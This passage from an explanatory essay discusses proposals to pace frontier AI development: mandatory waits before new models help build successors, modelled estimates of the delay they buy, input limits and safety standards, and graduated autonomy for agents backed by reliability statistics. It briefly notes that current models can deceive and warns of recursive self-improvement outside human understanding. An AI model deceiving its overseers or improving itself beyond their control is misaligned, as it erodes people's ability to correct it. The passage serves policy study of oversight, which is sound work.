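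*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently by themselves or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger systems. In terms of the formula, a pause then would have reduced speed without raising capacity much. Today's models do show such problems, so researchers can study them. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

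Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that includes a speed limit (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). After developing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

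Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. According to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei thinks even this is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. The wait also gives researchers more time to study the model before it contributes to its successor.

Critics have estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain. In the table, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

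| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). They used a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians with high uncertainty. A short wait has a modest effect in the model because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposals would not provide the year or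 two that Amodei had hoped for.

By similar modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also doesn't include the value of the security work Anthropic did during the delay, which could matter more than the days gained.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, six such waits would add only 84 days. He compares developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow it slightly.

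Lifland also favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the technology's benefits. They disagree partly about how much time alignment needs, which cannot be determined by calculating oversight demand.

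Waiting periods are only one way to control the pace. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes speed limits, limits on inputs such as the computing power companies use for development, and safety standards companies must meet before continuing. Leicht recommends combining all three, and notes that input limits are easy to measure but seem easy to game. He also wants to protect society's capacity to respond, because passing a law can take longer than developing a new generation of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point in July. According to Axios, he said on a podcast that society may need time to "harden" around new capabilities.

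According to Reece, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman have since proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise with confidence in safety and with people's own abilities. This resembles stopping at a low automated share, except that it restricts what each system can do. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state lawmakers asked the leading developers to agree to follow a common pacing framework until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capability.

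None of these proposals depends on the demand for oversight peaking mid-transition. Their supporters fear that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand and control AI, and Amodei considers full recursive self-improvement too dangerous for any company to attempt. A peak could weaken the case for waiting, since a company could argue for hurrying through partial automation to reach an easier stage. The better argument for delay is that some kinds of oversight capacity, such as knowledge of how new models behave, take time to build, and this argument holds even if demand never falls.

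### Widening autonomy as reliability is shown

Graduated autonomy sets a separate pace for each AI agent. People must approve most of an agent's actions at first and fewer as it proves reliable, but they keep control of actions that are risky or hard to reverse. An agent's autonomy can also be reduced, and Amazon Web Services recommends designing agents so that this happens automatically when a security problem occurs.

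This approach assumes that each agent needs less supervision as evidence of its reliability accumulates. It doesn't assume a peak either. Total demand for supervision can still rise if a company uses the time it saves to run more agents. If each agent needs a tenth as much checking but the company runs 20 times as many, the total doubles.

The more widely an agent is used, the more evidence of its reliability is needed. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 straight successes are just enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. At 100,000 tasks a year, a rate slightly below 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 failures. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes in a row, on tasks that resemble those the agent will face later.

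A clean record can also make an unreliable agent look safe if reviewers approve everything without reading it. Anthropic found that experienced users let its agents act without approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted them more often. These users may have sensibly switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

A long record for one agent can't rule out a fault that appears only when many copies act together. Before giving a thousand copies more freedom, a company could test them as a group, for example by cutting their connection to a shared service or sending them all the same misleading information. It could then count how many needed help at once and compare that with the number of people available to help.
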